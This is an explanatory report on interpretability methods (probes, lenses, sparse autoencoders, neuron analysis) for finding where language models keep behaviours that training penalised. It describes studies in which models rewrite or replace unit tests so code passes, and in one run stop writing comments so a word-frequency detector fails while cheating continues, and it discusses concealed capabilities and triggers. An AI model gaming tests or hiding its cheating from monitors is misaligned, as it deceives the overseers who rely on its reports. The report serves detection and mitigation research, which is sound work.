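# Locating the circuits behind penalised behaviours in language models

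## What it means for a model to keep a behaviour it was trained not to show

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far, and writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its abilities, including unwelcome ones, because the text contains abuse, fraud and recipes for poison as well as chemistry lessons. Later training makes some outputs less likely. A *penalised behaviour* is anything the model could do before this later training lowered its reward or its probability. Examples include producing toxic language, helping with a harmful request, gaming a test and admitting to a hidden aim.

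Training scores only what the model writes, so the computation behind a penalised behaviour may remain after the behaviour disappears from the output. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, need to find where in the network the model computes the behaviour and under what conditions it uses that computation.

### How a transformer builds an output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. The stream is therefore only the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added,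 and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary and assigns higher probability to tokens that match better. If a property of the text, such as rudeness, consistently shifts the stream along one line in the space of possible vectors, researchers call that line a *direction*.

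Each layer has two kinds of part. One kind, the *attention head*, moves information between positions. To update position $i$, a head computes $W_V h_j$ for each position $j$ it can draw on, where $h_j$ is the stream at $j$. It mixes these vectors using weights $A_{ij}$ and adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V h_j$ to the stream at $i$. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of positions (the weights $A_{ij}$) is separate from what the head copies (the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$). The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can delete one head's contribution and leave the others in that layer unchanged.

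The other part is the *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer), which works on one position at a time. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\varphi(k_i\cdot h),$$

where $\varphi$ is a function that lets positive numbers through and squashes negative ones towards zero. Each $i$ is one neuron. Its *key vector* $k_i$ sets the coefficient $m_i$ according to how strongly it matches the stream, and the layer then adds the neuron's *value vector* $v_i$ in that proportion. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading the layer as a kind of memory, in which a key picks out a pattern in the input and the value favours the tokens that tend to follow it. (Engineers use the word "value" for the heads' vectors $W_V h_j$ too, but a head recomputes those for every input, whereas $v_i$ is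 a fixed set of weights.)

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one neuron does to one token. If $e_w$ is the output vector of token $w$, then

$$p(w\mid h+m_i v_i)\ \propto\ \exp(e_w\cdot h)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i).$$

The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ is a static score that depends only on the weights, while the coefficient $m_i$ depends on the input. Suppose an insult has a static score of 2 for some neuron. With a coefficient of 1.5, the neuron multiplies the insult's unnormalised probability by $e^3$, or about twenty. With a coefficient of zero, the neuron has no effect, even though its value vector is the same. Training can therefore stop this neuron from promoting the insult by changing its value vector, by changing its key vector, or by changing an earlier layer so that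 the stream no longer matches the key. Only a change to the value vector changes the stored link between the neuron and the insult.

The formula is a simplification because it measures a neuron's push as though no later layer would respond to it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in newer models, the coefficient is a product of two matches, $\varphi(k_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)$. This product can easily be negative, in which case the neuron pushes against the tokens it would otherwise favour. A neuron also need not have a single meaning. Researchers call a pattern of activation that does have one describable meaning a *feature*, and it may be spread over many neurons. A *circuit* is all the components and connections that together compute a behaviour.

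### How training discourages an output

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. Developers collect examples of the requests they are worried about, attach replies such as "I can't help with that", and train the model to give those replies. The data need not include any harmful answers. Training makes the refusal more likely, and harmful answers become less likely because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one.

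Reinforcement learning instead scores answers that the model generates. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out before proposing their own, people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

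where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A developer who wants less of some behaviour gives it a low reward.

This objective has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

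with $Z(x)$ there to make the probabilities sum to one. The ideal product of the training is thus the old model, reweighted. Take $\beta=0.1$ and two answers whose rewards differ by one. The odds against the worse answer grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which will make it vanish from most tests, but any answer the old model could give keeps some probability as long as its reward is finite. And the formula constrains probabilities only. It leaves open which weights change to produce them.

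Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same objective without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. For two answers to one prompt the awkward term $Z$ is the same, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, and write $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since this training began. With $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the loss is

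$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\big].$$

The gradient of direct preference optimisation (DPO) pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. To discourage insults, a developer would supply many thousands of pairs, each containing a civil and a rude continuation of the same sentence.

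Pairs like that are expensive to collect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without them: each training example is one prompt, one answer and a label, desirable or undesirable. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Let $\Delta(y)$ again be the change in an answer's log-probability, and $z_0$ the reference point. The loss is

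$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_y-v(x,y)],\qquad v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(\Delta(y)-z_0)) & \text{desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-\Delta(y))) & \text{undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda_y$ equal to $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ to match the label. The reference point does the job that the partner answer does in DPO. In principle it is the KL divergence between the current model and the old one; in practice the method estimates it cheaply, by matching prompts with answers that belong to other prompts in the same batch. The two weights let a developer make up for lopsided data. With one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_D$ at ten to fifteen times $\lambda_U$, though they add that a lower ratio may suit tasks like preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad outputs matters most.

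In DPO, the weight on a pair of responses shrinks towards zero once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. In KTO, under mild conditions, an example stops contributing to training as its reward becomes extreme. Once an insult is improbable enough, therefore, training on it barely changes the model's parameters, however much of the machinery for producing it remains.

### Carrier, detector and gate

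Suppose two people ask a chatbot which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed. One wants to clean a bathroom safely, and the other writes that a neighbour deserves to be hurt. A model with good refusal training answers the first and declines the second. The components that retrieve the product names and make them likely to appear are the *carrier* of the answer. Those that represent the second user's harmful intent are the *detector*. The *gate* is whatever lets the carrier act or holds it back, depending on the detector. When the model declines the second request, it still has the answer but withholds it because of the detected intent.

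If the carrier is broken, neither user gets an answer, but both do if the detector is broken or the gate is stuck open. The last two faults produce the same behaviour, so only examining the model's internals would show that, with the gate stuck open, the model still represents the second user's intent.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) similarly divides refusal into detection, a gate that triggers the refusal, and later "amplifier" heads that strengthen it. By Frank's definition, a gate need not determine the response by itself. Frank uses "carriers" to mean components that deliver the refusal to the output, whereas in this report the carrier of a penalised behaviour is the machinery for the behaviour that the refusal replaces.

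Researchers look for the carrier to learn where a model computes a behaviour, and for the detector, the gate and the *condition* to learn when the model uses it. The condition is the property of the context that determines whether the behaviour appears. (A specific cue, such as a password, is called a *trigger*.) Answering one question may not answer the other. For example, a researcher who can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the model's activations has found a detector, but does not yet know whether the model could still answer the harmful ones.

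### Five possible outcomes of a penalty

The most thorough outcome is that training *erases* the carrier, but standards for erasure differ. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without a specified set of data. Few penalised behaviours come with such a set. Nobody can list every sentence from which a model learned to be rude, and, as Yoon and colleagues observe, an instruction to forget bomb-making doesn't specify how much ordinary chemistry the model must also forget. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker standard. It counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it with no change to the weights, and as erased if none does, even where light retraining could bring some of it back. A model could therefore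 meet this standard and fail the stricter one.

Training may also only weaken the carrier, so that it contributes less. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this representation-level attenuation and distinguishes it from behavioural suppression, where the model merely stops producing the output under ordinary prompts.

A *bypassed* carrier is intact but inactive. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed this account for DPO and toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They define a neuron's activation region as the set of stream vectors $h$ for which $\varphi(k_i\cdot h)>0$. Small changes in earlier layers can shift the stream out of that region, so the neuron no longer fires on the prompts that used to activate it, even though its key and value are unchanged.

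With a *gated* carrier, the behaviour still appears when some condition holds. Gating and bypassing can overlap, since an unusual enough prompt may push the residual stream back into the old region, and the bypass then works like a gate whose condition nobody chose. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, use the word "wrapper" for a minimal transformation on top of a capability that makes the capability look changed, and the word fits either case.

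Finally, the carrier may stay active while only its visible signs change. For example, a coding model might pass tests by writing code to fit those particular tests, and say so in its written reasoning. If training penalises the admission, the model may keep writing such code without mentioning it. Someone who counts only admissions would then wrongly conclude that the behaviour had stopped.

Researchers tell these outcomes apart by reading the model's activations (the numbers its components produce during a run), changing them, or retraining the model. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations,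 or subtracts one, to change what the model does. Retraining, the slowest check, involves training the model on examples of the behaviour and measuring how quickly it returns.

| Outcome | Probe | Intervention | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Does no better than on a model that never had the behaviour | Nothing already in the model restores it | About as slow as teaching it afresh |
| Weakened | Reads it less reliably | Amplifying the remnant restores part of it | Somewhere in between |
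| Bypassed | Reads what feeds the carrier, little after it | Reactivating the carrier restores it on ordinary prompts | Fast |
| Gated | Reads the condition; the carrier's activity varies with it | Opening the gate releases it without the condition | Fast, perhaps only under the condition |
| Active, signs changed | Reads it while the output looks clean | Ablating the carrier changes what the model does | Little to restore, except the signs |

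These predictions are for clean cases. One training run could erase part of a carrier and gate the rest, and each column of the table can mislead in different ways.

A probe can fail to detect a feature that is still present. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives an exact example from a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Two features, A and B, point in opposite directions, so at strengths $a$ and $b$ they contribute $(b-a)$ times B's vector to the compressed state. Other things being equal, an input with $a=0.3$ and no B produces the same state as an input with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.3$, so no classifier, however flexible, can determine from that state which input contained B.

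Shared directions also complicate interventions. If the directions of A and B have cosine $\rho$, removing B's direction leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of A's squared length, which is zero when the two are opposite. An ablation that stops a penalised behaviour may therefore also have stopped something harmless that lay along the same line, so the experimenter has to check. The experimenter also has to check whether a behaviour has really been restored. Samanta and colleagues count B as recovered only if the output separates inputs that contain B from inputs that do not; a larger output is not enough. Similarly, if steering makes a model swear in response to every prompt, the researcher may have forced the words out without finding the route by which the model used to produce them.

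Retraining a model to test whether it kept a behaviour can also teach it that behaviour. Almost any model can learn a short phrase in a few steps, so a fast return is informative only when compared with a control model that never had the behaviour. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) distinguishes retraining on the hidden item from retraining on data that doesn't contain it. A return after the second kind would be much stronger evidence that whatever produced the item survived, because the new data could not have taught it to the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tries to restore the missing representation in the model's intermediate layers using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into features. If this works, the original training suppressed the representation rather than deleting it. A failure is harder to interpret, since the representation may be gone or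 the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer.

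## What can be read from activations: probes, lenses and feature dictionaries

Reading activations is the way to look for a penalised behaviour that takes the least effort, because the model computes them anyway and nobody has to alter or retrain it. The researcher needs a rule that turns thousands of numbers into a description of what the model is doing. The rule can come from labelled examples (a probe), from the model's own output vectors (a lens), or from a second network that splits activations into parts (a feature dictionary).

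The main example below is *reward hacking*, where a model passes a test by illegitimate means, such as deleting the test instead of fixing the code that fails it. Developers penalise this when they catch it, but the reward for passing encourages it. Reward hacking is also convenient to study because one can usually tell from the finished code whether the model cheated.

### Linear probes

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A linear probe computes

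$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $w$ is a direction, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The simplest way to get $w$ is the *difference in means*: average the activations that have the property, average those that lack it, and subtract. Logistic regression instead adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can.

Suppose the stream had only two numbers. Two honest attempts at a programming task give $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two cheating attempts give $(3,2)$ and $(2,3)$. The averages are $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(2.5,2.5)$, and their difference is $w=(2,2)$. At the midpoint between the averages, $w\cdot h=6$, so setting $b=-6$ puts the boundary there. A new attempt at $(2,1.5)$ scores $7-6=1$, and $\sigma(1)=0.73$, so the probe narrowly classes it as cheating.

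Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. Probing works for many properties, including toxicity and whether a request is harmful, as distinct from whether the model refuses it.

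### Controls

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so probes can easily overfit. In $d$ dimensions, a linear rule can separate $d+1$ points in general position however they are labelled, so a perfect score on a few hundred training examples is uninformative. The probe has to work on examples it was not fitted to, and these have to differ from the training examples in the right way.

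If most attempts at a particular problem are cheats, a probe could score well by recognising the problem instead of the cheating. To check for this, researchers can give each problem a random label, apply it to every attempt at that problem, and train a new probe on those labels. If this probe does well on further attempts at the same problems, it has learned to tell problems apart, because the labels carry no other information. The remedy is to test on problems or topics that were left out of training. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on attempts at 375 programming problems and tested on 315 others. They also calculated the AUC within each problem before averaging, so that each cheat was compared only with honest attempts at the same problem.

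Surface wording is harder to control. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each concept they wanted to read, keeping length, structure and phrasing as similar as possible within a pair. In one pair, a worker judged on closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They derived the direction from 60 pairs and tested it on the other 20, and it ranked all 20 correctly at every layer they examined. But in all three shortcut pairs that Wu and Tang print, the dishonest sentence continues with "so I can" and the honest one with "so I should". A direction that picked up this difference in wording could also have ranked all 20 pairs correctly.

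The better evidence is that the direction also worked on computer code, which none of the pairs contained. It separated hacks from other coding attempts with an AUC of 0.97. Directions built for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57, so not just any direction in the stream would give this result.

### Three studies of reward hacking

Wu and Tang studied what happens inside a model while it learns to cheat. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems, and gave them write access to the function that runs the tests. No prompt suggested using this access. Both models tried to rewrite the tests almost at once, but wrote tests that their own solutions failed. After about ten training steps they went back to trying to solve the problems, mostly without success, and from about step 25 they replaced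 the tests with print statements that always passed.

Wu and Tang tracked the *shortcut*, *deception* and *evaluation awareness* directions through this training (evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that something will check its output). The average shortcut score rose along with the hacking rate, and stayed flat in models trained without write access. The deception score rose a little, but its values for hacks and honest attempts overlapped heavily. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama. Each direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with its counterpart from before reinforcement learning, so the training changed how strongly the models activated the shortcut direction but barely changed the direction itself.

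Wu and Tang take this to suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than deliberate strategy. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this comparison, because their shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, which is what the models were doing, while many of their deception sentences are about hidden agendas. Different deception sentences might have tracked hacking better.

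Wu and Tang also removed any positive component along the shortcut direction while the models generated their training attempts. The final hacking rate was 72.3% for Phi-4-mini, against 99.9% without the intervention, and 53.4% for Llama, against 78.9%. Most of the hacking remained, but the drop suggests that the direction overlaps with something the models use to hack. To rule out general disruption, they would need to compare this with removing a random direction of the same size.

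Their preferred method uses the shortcut score as a penalty. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, and an attempt whose score is $z$ standard deviations above the group's average has its reward $r$ changed to

$$r'=r\,(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)).$$

Wu and Tang describe reading the score at the last token of the prompt, but all attempts in a group share that prompt, so the score can differ between them only if it is read from the answer. With $\alpha=1$ a successful hack still earns something, and Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time. With $\alpha=2$ the factor is negative for every $z$ above zero, because $\sigma(z)$ is then more than a half, and the rate fell to 24.9%. For Llama it fell to 15.1%. The score is therefore a useful label for hacks, but these results are weak evidence that the direction causes them, because an outside language model that read the attempts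 and penalised those that looked like hacks reduced the rates to 31.6% and 23.6%.

Jiang and colleagues used a much larger dataset of 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at competition programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing and running code. They had to prompt the model to cheat, using some system prompts that told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts took a shortcut. Another language model labelled the attempts, and in a human audit of 305 of them, 97% of the labels matched the human judgements.

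Their main probe scores every generated token from the streams at layers 18 and 24, then averages the eight highest scores. Its AUC on unseen problems was 0.987. A classifier given 22 simple features of the finished files reached 0.985, and one that used only word frequencies reached 0.953, so most of what the activations revealed was also present in the code. The probe's advantage is speed. Three quarters of the way through the model's last turn, its AUC was already 0.949. A rival method, which appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" and then reads the activations there, had an AUC of 0.902 at the same point and took about ten times as long to run.

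The choice of training labels mattered more than the choice of probe. Jiang and colleagues labelled each attempt in two ways: whether the model tried to cheat, and whether the cheat succeeded by passing the visible tests while failing hidden ones. On problems where the model could edit the tests, the main probe detected attempted cheating with an AUC of 0.981 when trained on attempts, but 0.650 when trained on successes. The AUC of a simpler probe that averages over tokens fell from 0.962 to 0.303, so this probe ranked many failed cheats below honest work. A detector trained on successful cheats may therefore detect competence rather than attempts to cheat.

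Using the probe as a penalty in reinforcement learning cut the share of passing solutions that were cheats from 82–91% to 1–5%, provided the penalty was large enough. A pass earned 1 point, so at a maximum penalty of 0.5 a detected cheat still scored higher than an honest failure, and 81% of passes remained cheats. When Jiang and colleagues penalised the word-frequency score instead, the model stopped writing comments in its cheating code, the score's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating returned to 46% of passes in training. Their probe, which was not used to train the model in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheats. It also kept working in the runs where it was the penalty, though in general training against a probe can make the probe fail while the behaviour continues. *HACKTRACE* intervenes on training, as Wu and Tang's penalty does, so its success shows that the readout is accurate,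 but not that the model hacks by means of what the probe reads.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by changing a model's activations without changing its weights. The study used 103 long transcripts, of up to 120 turns, in which Qwen3.5-27B worked on programming tasks with tests deliberately corrupted so that only a hack could pass. Of these transcripts, 42 end in a successful hack. A language model marked the passages where Qwen hacked and those where it explicitly declined to. For each kind of passage, Meek and colleagues averaged the activations and subtracted the average for the other passages in the same transcript, which gave them a hack vector and a decline vector.

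These two vectors turned out to be fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.35. Both kinds of passage tend to come late, just before the model acts, so a probe for hacking against everything else would partly have read "about to finish". Meek and colleagues therefore scaled both vectors to length one and used the difference, which is perpendicular to their sum and so contains none of what the two share equally. Call this direction $u$, scaled to length one. During reasoning they applied a cap at layer 35:

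$$h\leftarrow h-\max(0,\;u\cdot h-\tau)\,u.$$

If the projection on $u$ is below the threshold $\tau$, nothing happens. If it is above, the cap brings it down to $\tau$.

Without any intervention, the model hacked 27% of the corrupted tasks and solved 75% of the originals. Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. The best result came from a vector that Meek and colleagues trained directly to make honest continuations more likely. With it, the model hacked none of the corrupted tasks and solved 82% of the originals. A written list of rules in the prompt did nearly as well, with 2% hacked, though the researchers expect its effect to wear off in long sessions. The vectors also reduced hacking on questions unrelated to code. When Meek and colleagues pushed the model along $u$ while it was writing short stories, the protagonists told more lies.

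The stories suggest that $u$ covers more than cheating at code. It is also unclear which part of the circuit the cap acts on. Because $u$ runs from declining to hacking, capping it might weaken the carrier of the hack, or it might shift a gate towards declining and leave the carrier intact. The evidence comes from one model, with directions fitted to 24 transcripts.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

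In the earlier example of a stream with two numbers, suppose the cheating depends on a later neuron whose key vector is $(1,0)$, so it responds only to the first number. The second number rises and falls with the first in the training data, perhaps because it represents a difficult problem, but no later component uses it. The probe $w=(2,2)$ weights both numbers equally, and its output for an attempt at $(2,3)$ is 0.98. Setting the second number to zero lowers that output to 0.12, but the neuron's input is still 2, so the model cheats exactly as before.

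Steering along $w$ would still work here. Subtracting $w$ from $(2,3)$ gives $(0,1)$, and the neuron stops firing, even though half of what the experimenter removed had no effect. A successful intervention along a probe's direction therefore shows that the direction overlaps with something the model uses, but not how much.

The layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the best place to intervene on it. Henry's blog post *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (2026) compared removing a concept at the layer where it separates most cleanly from its opposite with removing it slightly later, where the concept's direction has stopped rotating. Removal at the later layer reduced the separation more in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. For negation in GPT-2-XL, 59% of the separation remained after removal at the most readable layer, compared with 31% after removal at the later one.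 These figures measure how distinct the concept remains inside the model, not how removing it changes what the model writes.

The idea that one direction stands for one concept is disputed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, each at a different strength. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steer towards separate tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Using a linear probe assumes that a larger projection means more of the same property, which is false in these cases. A fair objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may be rare among directions that arise on their own. Hewitt replies that a difference in means is also an odd object, and that nobody has said precisely what would make a direction natural.

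Failed probes are no easier to interpret. Suppose a property is present at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and absent at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Both classes have mean $(0.5,0.5)$, so the difference in means is zero. No straight line separates the classes, although a small nonlinear network can easily do so. In the worse case described in the previous section, two opposite features cancel, and no classifier can recover them from that state.

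Most failures have more ordinary causes, such as the wrong layer, the wrong token or the wrong labels. The probes that Jiang and colleagues trained on successful cheats missed most of the failed ones, but probes of the same design found them from the same activations when trained with different labels. On a different set of programming tasks, their main probe had an AUC of only 0.634, while another probe that combines the same layers differently had 0.917. If they had tried only the main probe, they might have concluded that the activations didn't contain the information.

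### Reading activations as words

A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. The *logit lens* needs no labels, because it applies the model's own last step, the comparison with each token's output vector $e_w$, at an earlier layer:

1. Take the stream $h_\ell$ after some intermediate layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, $N$.
3. Compute $e_w\cdot N(h_\ell)$ for every token $w$ and list the tokens with the highest values.
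4. Repeat at other layers to see where a word gains or loses ground.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request. If its middle layers favoured the name of a chemical and only the last few favoured "sorry", that would suggest the circuit behind the penalised behaviour had been active and something later overrode it.

However, the lens skips every layer after $\ell$, and early layers may store information in a form that only later layers turn into words. In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a successor, the *Jacobian lens*, in the Transformer Circuits Thread. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, and here it accounts for the later layers. The method averages these matrices over many token positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters,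 fit a Jacobian to each, and learn weights that in practice discard the bad clusters. Natural language autoencoders go further and describe an activation in sentences.

Meek and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to check their directions. At the hacking end of $u$ it returned words such as "trick" and "disguised", and at the other end Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct", which is reassuring. The most effective direction in the study, the trained vector that had eliminated hacking, could not be interpreted this way. The lens returned digits at one end, and *printStats* and a Latvian word for getting acquainted at the other.

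### Sparse autoencoders

A lens describes the whole stream at once, when the stream is a sum of many things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to take the sum apart. It is a small network trained on a large collection of activations from one place in the model, and it works in two steps:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

The first step turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

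$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

which rewards accurate rebuilding and charges for every active feature. The result is a dictionary of directions, of which only a few should be active at any time.

The stream can store more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. This is called *superposition*. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions along directions 120 degrees apart, at $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves the right answer. If the first two are active together, the same calculation gives $0.5$, $0.5$ and $0$, which identifies the right features but at half strength. If all three are active, the stream is zero and nothing can be read from it.

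The features in a dictionary are unlabelled. According to Goel, Kauvar and Turner, the standard way to characterise a feature is to look at the text snippets that activate it most strongly, and researchers also apply the logit lens to its direction to see which tokens it promotes. The snippets can mislead if the feature also activates weakly on other text, and the logit lens can mislead if the feature acts only through later layers.

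A sparse autoencoder also never reconstructs an activation exactly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The lost information might concern a behaviour that training has already made rare.

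### Neurons or learned features

Researchers turned to feature dictionaries because neurons looked unreadable. A single neuron often responded to several unrelated kinds of text. One proposed explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons would have to use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. That January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

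The broadest claim is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing.

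In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supply measurements to go with the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That test is easy for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado. A more impressive result is that, in the range where neurons fire strongly, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

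In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine which tokens a neuron promotes rather than which inputs activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both a prompt about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist, as one would expect from a fixed value vector. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

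The stronger conclusions face good objections. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, again allowing 2.9% extra loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A circuit with hundreds of thousands of parts may be too big for anyone to follow, even if each part is readable. Goodfire's test had also left untouched one block that processes every token. If that block is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not the 7.8% that the original figure implies.

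The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim accepts that many neurons are easier to interpret than people thought, but doubts that neurons are enough to explain a model. Language models appear to carry out more separate computations, including recalling facts, than they have neurons, which would be hard if each neuron did only one thing. Heimersheim also worries that a neuron's strongest activations give a plausible but incomplete account of what it does. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting superposition in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, neurons would be good units for describing what a layer computes, but researchers would still need probes or dictionaries to read what the residual stream carries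 between layers.

The dispute matters less for safety work than it might seem, because the tools can be compared on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained ones. A trained probe is therefore probably the better choice when labelled examples of the behaviour are available, and neurons are more useful when they are not.

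Penalised behaviours are a hard case for any of these units because they are rare in ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for Goodfire's tests to be run on jailbreaks, malicious prompts and other unusual inputs, where surprises are most likely. Such tests would be particularly useful for carriers that training has weakened. A weakened carrier may contribute only a little to each token, which would place it among the activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero, and removing it would hardly change the average loss on ordinary text.

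## Comparing a model before and after training, and retraining it

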